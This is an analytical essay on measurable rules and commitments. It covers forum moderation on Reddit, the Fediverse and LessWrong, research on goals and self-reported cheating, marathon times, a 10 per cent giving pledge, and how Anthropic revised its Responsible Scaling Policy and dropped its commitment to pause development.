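Moderators often add rules after something has gone wrong, so members' opinion might have recovered without a rule. That could explain why opinion improved but not why the improvement faded, since opinion should have stayed above a yearly average that included the bad period. Leibmann and colleagues suggest that members are partly responding to a sign that moderators are paying attention. Alternatively, the rule may keep working while people stop mentioning it. If a rule against spam succeeds, members may thank the moderators at first and later have no reason to think about spam. Researchers would have to measure the amount of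 spam to find out whether the rule was still working.

### Rules that other communities are meant to see

Some rules come from other communities and have little to do with controlling members. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 people who ran communities on Reddit, Fandom's fan encyclopedias, or the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Few started with their own ideas for rules. Most looked for a template in another community, then copied or adapted it.

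On the Fediverse, many administrators copied another server's rules in full and never changed them. An administrator can block an entire server so that its members can't interact with anyone on the administrator's own server, so new administrators wanted to show others that they moderated responsibly. Several took their rules from mastodon.social because it was large and well known. Other communities used rules to distinguish themselves from similar ones. The person who ran both r/explainlikeimfive and r/nostupidquestions kept strict rules in the first and loose rules in the second so that each would attract a different kind of discussion.

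A copied rule can help convince other administrators that a server is well moderated even if no member reads it, so a study that looks only for better conduct may wrongly conclude that the rule failed. Copying also makes written rules a poor guide to how well a server moderates, because a careless administrator can paste the same text as a diligent one. Administrators have more reason to paste it when others readily accept it as evidence. Those who want to know how a server treats abuse would learn more by reporting some and seeing what happens.

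Interviewees also gave practical reasons for rules. For example, an encyclopedia of fashion trends banned pages about people's personal styles after an influx of new contributors. Kiene and colleagues can't say how common each motive is. They interviewed only people who ran communities, and they recruited from groups of communities with similar rules, which probably made copying look more common than it is.

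### How LessWrong limits unpopular members

In 2023, LessWrong's members debated an official list of norms, and the site's moderators introduced automatic limits on how often some people could post, based on votes instead of on any list. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, the moderator Raemon explained that moderators had been spending about 20 minutes a day, or about 120 hours a year, reviewing new or unpopular members, and found it tiring to keep deciding when to act.

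The program uses four figures:

- total karma, the net votes a member has ever received;
- recent karma, the net votes from other people on the member's last 20 posts and comments;
- last month's karma, the part of recent karma that comes from things published in the past 30 days;
- the number of different people who have downvoted the member's recent contributions.

The limits on comments, as of January 2025, were as follows.

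| Karma | Other conditions | Limit on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | None | 3 a day |
| Total −1 or lower | None | 1 a day |
| Recent 1 or lower | Total below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent −1 or lower | At least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent −5 or lower | At least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent −15 or lower | At least 4 downvoters, total 500 or lower | 1 every 3 days |
| Last month −30 or lower | At least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 a week |

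Similar thresholds limit how often members can post, from twice a week for a new member to once every four weeks for someone with recent karma of −60. According to a later note, moderators now apply the escalating limits only to members with negative total karma, because they had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid restricting good contributors. Several of the listed thresholds don't include that condition, so a member can't tell from the page alone which limits apply.

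Suppose 18 of a member's last 20 comments have 2 points each, for a total of 36. If the other two total −37, recent karma is −1 and the listed limit is one comment an hour. If they total −41, recent karma is −5 and the limit is one comment a day. One reader used an example like this to argue that the thresholds were arbitrary, since a few votes on two unpopular comments could change which limit applied.

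Readers also found ways to exploit the system. Someone who has reached a limit can post bland comments that nobody votes on until the unpopular ones are no longer among the last 20. Friends can upvote a member's old comments. Three or four people can downvote someone together, and an angry opponent can use a strong vote, which counts for several ordinary ones. Raemon had required several downvoters to prevent one person from causing a limit. But people who comment often tend to collect a few downvoters even if most readers like them, and one strong downvote can then be enough to trigger the limit.

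The moderators had noticed the trick with bland comments and planned to act only if it became a problem. They could also manually impose a harsher limit on anyone who gamed the system, much as Wikipedia's administrators can block an editor who stays just inside the three-revert rule. The moderators warned that organized upvoting might count as voter fraud and lead to a ban. To deal with strong votes, a moderator suggested asking voters separately whether they wanted a person to comment less. The member who had raised the problem expected people to answer without knowing the person's history.

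Honest members changed their behaviour too. One ironically advised others to avoid, among other things, true statements that most readers didn't already know. Another became reluctant to strongly downvote anything except the worst comments. If many people did the same, votes would no longer reflect what readers thought of a comment, and the program would have worse information than before it started using votes. Unlike the bland comments, this change would come from people trying to be fair.

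These comments show what can go wrong but not how often. A moderator thought very few people were affected but gave no figures, and accepted that even rare penalties could discourage people from posting. Another member had to wait seven days to dispute that estimate, and the moderator agreed that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed bad. Even with exact thresholds, members couldn't always predict penalties. One was sure that none of the published conditions applied, then found on another page that the cause was low karma on the last 20 contributions, a condition on the published list.

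At one point, LessWrong's policy on writing with AI set a minimum number of minutes of work for a given amount of text. At a minute for every 50 words, for example, a post of 1,000 words would need 20 minutes. The requirement is exact, but readers can't measure whether a writer met it because they see only the text. A dishonest writer can claim to have spent the time, but honest writers still learn roughly how much care others expect, as players in the common-fund experiment did from a stated minimum.

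### Banning a member by judgment

The automatic limits were little help with the site's hardest case, Said Achmiz, a long-standing member whose critical comments usually attracted upvotes. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's chief moderator, announced a three-year ban in August 2025 in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. He wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment better.

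Habryka describes a pattern in which Achmiz asks a short question that implies an author has done something wrong, the author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate. According to Habryka, Achmiz denies having judged anyone if asked what standard he is applying. Habryka guesses that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author. He thinks many authors give up and don't post again.

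Each question could come from curiosity, so no single comment has to break a rule. Habryka adds that by the third or fourth reply, most readers have left and nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active members. Karma is then a poor guide to what the community thinks, so an automatic limit based on it would be unreliable at the point where the damage occurs.

Habryka also argues that hard-to-detect offences deserve heavier punishment, since deterrence depends on the expected penalty, as it did with secret checks on the planning forum. If offenders have a one in ten chance of getting caught, the punishment must be more than ten times the gain to deter them. But veiled hostility is hard to detect partly because it looks like honest criticism, so moderators will also mistake honest criticism for hostility. The calculation leaves out those mistakes, and heavier punishment makes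 each one more harmful.

The announcement sets out precedents for future decisions, which gives other members some guidance without a fixed rule. Habryka also acknowledges in it that Achmiz did the site good. Members had told him that LessWrong forces people to get their arguments together, and Achmiz's comments were often part of the reason. Habryka thinks that critics like Achmiz help prevent a culture of empty praise, but that Achmiz was also moving the site towards a culture of sneering.

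In May 2026 a friend of Achmiz's published a long reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. It argues that a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including errors the author considers unimportant. It also objects that Habryka describes Achmiz's dismissals of authors' answers without considering whether the answers were good. In one exchange, an author claimed that his post taught readers enough about yeast to make hard cider, and Achmiz cited instructions according to which simple methods gave poor results. If Achmiz was right, the author's frustration isn't evidence that Achmiz behaved badly.

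Habryka's account suggests that a clearer rule would have been easy to exploit. If LessWrong banned explicit insults, a commenter who never states an accusation would always comply. The remedy favored in the reply doesn't require moderators to judge motives. LessWrong already lets authors ban a user from their own posts, which the reply describes as less intrusive than a site-wide ban and as impartial, since every author has the same power over every commenter.

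The author's ban is fairer in that sense, but an author can abuse it to silence a critic who has found a real mistake, and readers then lose the correction valued so highly in the reply. The ban also does little for a new author who leaves after one discouraging thread. A site-wide ban avoids both problems only if the moderators are right about the critic, and it removes the critic's good criticism along with the bad.

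LessWrong could instead have tried a measurable rule that limited each commenter to, say, three replies under a post unless the author invited more. The rule would have applied to everyone and shortened the exchanges that Habryka found so burdensome, without anyone having to decide what Achmiz meant. But a commenter could put ten questions into one reply, and an author could escape a valid objection by waiting for the critic to run out of replies. It is hard to guess whether these problems would have been less serious than the loss of a hundred hours of moderators' time a year, but the moderators could have tested the rule on some posts.

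### What each kind of evidence can establish

Matias's experiment is the best evidence that displaying rules can improve newcomers' compliance, because he randomly assigned which discussions showed the notice. But it covered one heavily moderated community for a month, and he warns that other communities might see different results. Leibmann and colleagues' data cover thousands of communities over more than five years, which is enough to show which patterns are widespread, but not whether the rules caused them. The Achmiz dispute shows that critics can do a kind of harm that vote counts would probably miss. The people who chose to write about him are not a representative sample of the authors he discouraged or helped, so the dispute can't establish how many critics behave this way or whether LessWrong improved after the ban.

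LessWrong could learn more from its own records because its limits start at exact karma scores. Members whose recent karma is −4 are presumably much like those at −5, but only those at −5 are limited to one comment a day. Moderators could compare the two groups over the next three months, without knowing which was which, to see whether the limit led people to write better comments or to leave. The comparison would work only if members hadn't been posting bland comments to get back above the cutoff, so moderators would first have to check whether unusually many people had scores just above it.

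## Pledges and other measurable commitments

LessWrong imposed its comment limits on members, but people also set measurable rules for themselves, such as stopping work at six or pledging a tenth of their income to charity. They should have less reason to resent a rule they chose than one somebody else imposed, and they know their own goal better than a moderator could. But they can also easily cheat, because they count their own breaches and grant their own exceptions. It isn't obvious why a person who can decide each case on its merits would choose to follow a numerical rule instead.

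### Bargaining with a later self

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave them worse off than walking away, and a seller who knows about the bet has little choice but to accept $16,000. Schelling later applied the same idea to people who bargain with themselves, such as smokers who throw away their cigarettes because they expect to want one that night.

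The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained why a person might need protection from their own later choices. In his account, people value a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away at roughly

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. This is called hyperbolic discounting. Value drops steeply over the first days of delay and slowly after that, so a preference can reverse as a reward gets close. It could not reverse if people took the same fraction off for each day of delay.

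Suppose a member of the planning forum is tempted every night to send a sharp reply. Sending it is worth 6 immediately, while holding back is worth 10 the next day, when the thread is still civil. With *k* = 1, holding back is worth only 10/2 = 5 at the moment of temptation, so the member sends the reply. A day earlier, sending was worth 3 and holding back 3.3, so the member meant to hold back.

Ainslie's remedy is a personal rule, which makes tonight's choice a test case for later ones. A member who believes that giving in tonight means giving in on the following nights too will compare the combined rewards of giving in on all those nights with the combined rewards of holding out.

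| Nights that seem to depend on tonight's choice | Value of replying | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 20.2 |

The rule works here without any outside penalty, but only if the member sees tonight as a precedent for at least three more nights.

### Why "act reasonably" is easy to get around

A member whose rule is "don't reply when I'm too annoyed to be fair" can decide at 11.20 p.m. that they aren't too annoyed. Their reply then doesn't count as a breach or set a precedent, which puts them back in the first row of the table. If the rule is "no replies after 11 p.m.", a reply at 11.20 breaks it whatever their mood. They can still send it, but they'll know they broke the rule.

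A bright line also needs to be somewhere people will stop. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives the example of his wanting to stop playing a computer game by midnight. At midnight, he would lose almost no sleep by playing for ten more minutes, but the same is true at 12.10, so he could go on until dawn. If he instead regards midnight as the only line he is likely to respect, he has to choose between stopping then and probably playing all night. This is easier to believe about midnight, because it is a round number, than about 12.10, which nothing distinguishes from 12.20.

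In Alexander's other example, Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might sensibly decide to take five and give the money to charity. But after five pills he cares slightly less about pacifism than he did when he made the plan, and he may think another five would do no harm. Alexander suggests that Gandhi fix the limit beforehand, perhaps by handing his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Such a limit is useful when each concession changes the judgment of the person deciding on the next one.

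Schelling had made a similar point about war in *Arms and Influence* (1966). "No gas" is a simple limit for two enemies to observe, he wrote, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and when. He thought enemies could keep to "no gas" without ever discussing it.

The same precision causes problems when a personal rule doesn't fit the situation, as Kaplow would expect of any rule. The forum member can't correct a dangerous mistake at 11.20 without breaking the rule or adding an exception, and a second exception is easier to add than the first. Ainslie also warned that people who rely on personal rules can become rigid, stop noticing lapses they would rather not see, or give up after a single failure because they take it as proof that they can't keep the rule.

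### What specific goals do to performance

Psychologists have studied numerical goals far more than personal rules. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's *A Theory of Goal Setting and Task Performance* (1990) reviewed nearly 400 studies, most of which found that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. In a 1975 study by Latham and James Baldes, logging-truck drivers had been loading their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight limit. They were soon loading them to about 90 per cent after being given a goal of 94 per cent, with no reward for reaching it. Locke and Latham say the effect depends on people being committed to the goal, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals.

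*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) examined what happens when people report their own results, which are harder to check than a truck's weight. The researchers gave 154 students one minute to make as many words as possible from seven letters, and repeated the task with different letters for a total of seven rounds. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, apparently anonymously, whether they had made nine valid words. The researchers could match each report to the words the student had written by using a unique set of letters in a final round.

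| Result | Do your best | Goal of nine | Goal of nine, with $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with nine or more valid words | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Rounds reported as having nine or more | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 11% | 23% | 30% |
| Rounds with exactly eight valid words that students reported as nine or more | 15% | 34% | 48% |

Students with the paid goal succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than those told to do their best, according to the reports. Based on the words they wrote, the difference was about 12 points, so nearly two-fifths of the apparent gain was false. The remaining gain is uncertain, because the average number of valid words didn't differ significantly between the groups.

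Carelessness can't explain the pattern, since careless students would also have understated their results, and those with goals overstated much more often than they understated. Even without payment, students with a goal overstated more than those told to do their best, and Schweitzer and colleagues couldn't establish that payment made it worse. This matters for pledges because people usually get no reward for keeping them and report their own results. A clear threshold removes the excuse that nobody knows what counts as success, but it also creates near misses, and the students were most tempted to lie when they were one word short.

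Most students in every group never overstated. They had also been assigned their goal, and Schweitzer and colleagues point out that people might respond differently to a goal they had chosen themselves.

### An argument about side effects

Ordóñez and Schweitzer later wrote a more general warning about goals, *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), with Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman. They compared goals to a prescription drug with serious side effects. Besides dishonesty, they worried that goals narrow people's attention. In an experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph that contained grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a specific goal of correcting one kind.

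Ordóñez and colleagues also argued that people treat a goal as a ceiling. They cited a study of New York taxi drivers who aimed to earn a set amount each day and went home early when it rained, because higher demand let them reach that amount sooner. The example is uncertain, because economists who later analysed other data disagreed about whether taxi drivers behave this way.

Locke and Latham replied angrily that the case against goals rested on "largely anecdotes", and asked whether the cheating experiment was "a typical finding" (both quoted in the rejoinder by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, 2009). They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that the finding wasn't typical, but said this was because few experiments on goals had given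 anyone a chance to cheat, neglect other work or take unhealthy risks.

That answer is partly persuasive. Hundreds of experiments in which people can only work harder or less hard are good evidence that goals raise the thing being counted, but they can't show how often goals harm something else. The rejoinder doesn't show that either, and the harm in its additional cases, such as General Motors' campaign for 29 per cent of the American car market, had many other causes. Both sides' evidence is compatible with goals doing more good than harm when the count is close to its purpose and somebody can check it, as with the logging trucks.

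### Running to a round number

Marathon runners mostly choose their own goals and can't easily misreport their times. Allen, Dechow and colleagues analysed 9.5 million finishing times in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2014). About 51 per cent more runners finished in the minute before three hours than in the minute after. At four hours, the difference was about 30 per cent. The published version (2017) used 9.8 million times and reached the same conclusion.

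Hardly any of these runners could win money. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are also round numbers, but they explain little of the pattern, because it remains among runners for whom the round number wasn't a qualifying time. It also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which are unlikely to have official pacemakers.

Part of the effect came from extra effort near the end. Runners usually tire, and those on course to finish well before or well after four hours ran the last 2.2 kilometres 8 to 11 per cent slower than the first 40. Those on course to finish within a few minutes of four hours slowed by only 6 to 8 per cent, even though the four-hour target was arbitrary and nobody enforced it.

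The 2007 Chicago Marathon was run in heat of nearly 90 degrees Fahrenheit, and only about 3 per cent of the runners in a separate survey met the goal they had stated beforehand. Finishing times still bunched just before 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. Many runners seem to have aimed for the next round number after missing their first goal, which is mildly reassuring given Ainslie's fear that one failure ends all effort.

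A faster time is also close to what most runners want, at least on race day. But finishing times can't show whether runners comfortably on pace to finish under four hours would have pushed harder without a target, or whether anyone ran through an injury to beat one.

### Pledging a tenth of one's income

Giving What We Can was founded in Oxford in 2009. People who take its main pledge promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income, until they retire, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others".

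The pledge therefore combines a measurable rule with a standard. A pledger can calculate 10 per cent from a payslip but has to judge which organizations are effective. Someone who gives exactly a tenth to a charity they have never looked into follows the rule but neglects the standard.

A number helps people follow through on giving, the part of the pledge that is easiest to put off. Someone who resolves only to give generously can decide every December that the year was too expensive, and may be right each time. Ten per cent stands out as a figure because of its long history as the tithe. It is large enough to matter to the recipient but small enough for many people in rich countries to afford.

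A number also limits what people ask of themselves. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people should perhaps give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. Few people will do that, and someone who accepts the argument but can't live up to it may give nothing. In a 2014 essay, *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable*, Alexander defended 10 per cent partly as a ceiling that lets people decide they have done their share.

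It is hard to tell whether people keep the pledge, because the main evidence is the donations they choose to report. Someone who stops reporting may have stopped giving, or may just have stopped filling in the form. Stricter checks would help, but they might make giving feel like an obligation and put people off.

Giving What We Can estimated how much money it had moved to effective charities from 2020 to 2022. The share of pledgers who recorded donations fell over the years, but those who did record them gave more, and the organization concluded that the average pledger's giving held steady or rose. A later evaluation, with new data and a different method, found that average giving falls over time.

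The two conclusions are fairly easy to reconcile. The average depends on how many pledgers keep giving and how much they give. The first falls over time while the second rises, so a modest change in either estimate can turn a rise in the average into a fall. Suppose 100 pledgers give $5,000 each in their first year, or $500,000 in total. If only 60 still give some years later, they have to average about $8,300 to keep the total the same. At $7,000 each, they would be giving 40 per cent more than before, but the total would have dropped by 16 per cent.

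A fall in the average doesn't mean the pledge failed, because its effect is the difference between what pledgers give and what they would have given without it. Pledgers were presumably more generous than most people to begin with. A pledger who gives 6 per cent after ten years has broken the promise but may still be giving far more than they otherwise would have.

The evidence doesn't settle whether 10 per cent is a floor or a ceiling. Researchers could look for bunching at 10 per cent, as in the marathon times, but it would appear both if the pledge had raised people from 3 per cent to 10 and if it had led people who would otherwise have given 15 to give only 10. Researchers would also need to know what the same people gave before they pledged, and to compare them with similar people who didn't pledge.

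The risk that 10 per cent becomes a ceiling is probably greatest among high earners. Giving 10 per cent leaves someone on $30,000 with $27,000 and someone on $300,000 with $270,000. In a 2018 survey of people interested in effective giving, pledgers who earned more than $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than those who earned less than $30,000. So the people who most reliably give 10 per cent may be the ones who could most easily give more. They are free to do so, because the pledge is to give "at least" 10 per cent, and Giving What We Can also offers a pledge to give away everything above a chosen living allowance. Neither does much to encourage further giving by a donor who has come to define generosity as giving 10 per cent, which would be a case of Nguyen's value capture.

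### Anthropic's promise to pause

Organizations also try to constrain their later judgment. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

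The 2023 version divided models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.

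Anthropic's policy was more exact than a promise to develop AI responsibly, but less exact than the three-revert rule. It set a numerical testing schedule, but deciding whether a model "substantially" increased a risk took judgment. Anthropic also kept the right to revise the policy, and had indicated that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Many outsiders nevertheless understood the policy as Anthropic binding itself in advance.

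Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said that, after more than two years with the policy, it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and published Risk Reports, with provisions for external review.

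In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the roadmap and reports but noted that these still depend largely on what the company says about itself. They feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

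That preference is reasonable if the choice is between an honest policy and an empty one. It is less convincing as a reason to weaken a commitment, because people make commitments for times when keeping them is hard. If a company may drop a pledge once it expects not to keep it, the pledge provides little assurance.

Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate provisions on how to select external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain.

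### Was it Goodhart's law?

The end of Anthropic's pause commitment was not a Goodhart failure, in which a measure stops working once it becomes a target. In that case, Anthropic's models would have stayed below the thresholds in the company's tests while becoming dangerous in ways the tests missed, perhaps because developers had learned to build models that scored well on them. The company would technically have kept its promise, and the remedy would have been better tests.

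The tests did have weaknesses. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the tests hadn't shown that the model needed the third level's safeguards, but the company couldn't rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. Even with perfect tests, the company could still have dropped its promise to pause.

Enforcement was weak. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, interpreted the results and could amend the policy, so nobody else held a forfeit like Gandhi's possessions. This explains how the company could change course, but not why it wanted to. The most likely reason is competition, as the new condition about competitors suggests. A pause sets a developer back more when its rivals are close behind, and it may do little for safety if they carry on. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered compared with what the company had learned about the policy, because they can't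 see its deliberations and either motive could easily have led to the same revision.

A donation of $3,000 under the 10 per cent pledge helps its recipients whether or not anyone else gives, so the main threat to the pledge is the donor's own reluctance. A pause by one company, however, reduces the danger much less if others take its place, and a pledge that protects the company from its own temptation doesn't change what its rivals do. Schelling's work suggests a promise to pause if others do, with some way for each to check on the rest. Such a promise is easier to keep, but it achieves nothing if the others never agree.

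### When a commitment protects its goal

A measurable commitment is most useful when a person's judgment is good in advance and predictably worse at the moment of decision. For example, a rule against posting after 11 p.m. can help a forum member who is fair during the day but cruel late at night. A member who is just as unfair during the day will write the same replies earlier and still have a perfect record of compliance. Before adopting a number, people can ask what they would do if they met it but still hadn't achieved the goal. A runner would train differently, and a donor might look harder at where the money goes. Someone who can't think of anything they would do has probably started to treat the number as the goal.

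It also helps if a pledge's wording keeps the part that can't be counted, as Giving What We Can's does, and if someone else can see the result. Students in a study by Schweitzer and colleagues lied when they thought nobody could match their reports to their work, and the researchers suggest that goals may do less harm where performance is visible. A donor could show a friend the receipts once a year.

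People still need to be able to correct a badly made commitment. If changes take effect only after a delay, they can do this without giving in to the temptation the commitment was meant to resist. The forum member might allow themselves to change the 11 p.m. rule only in the morning, and only for the following week. A company could give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard and let outside reviewers publish their objections in the meantime. Because a delay that long would be hard to bear in a race with competitors, outsiders could learn something from it about how much the company was prepared to give up.
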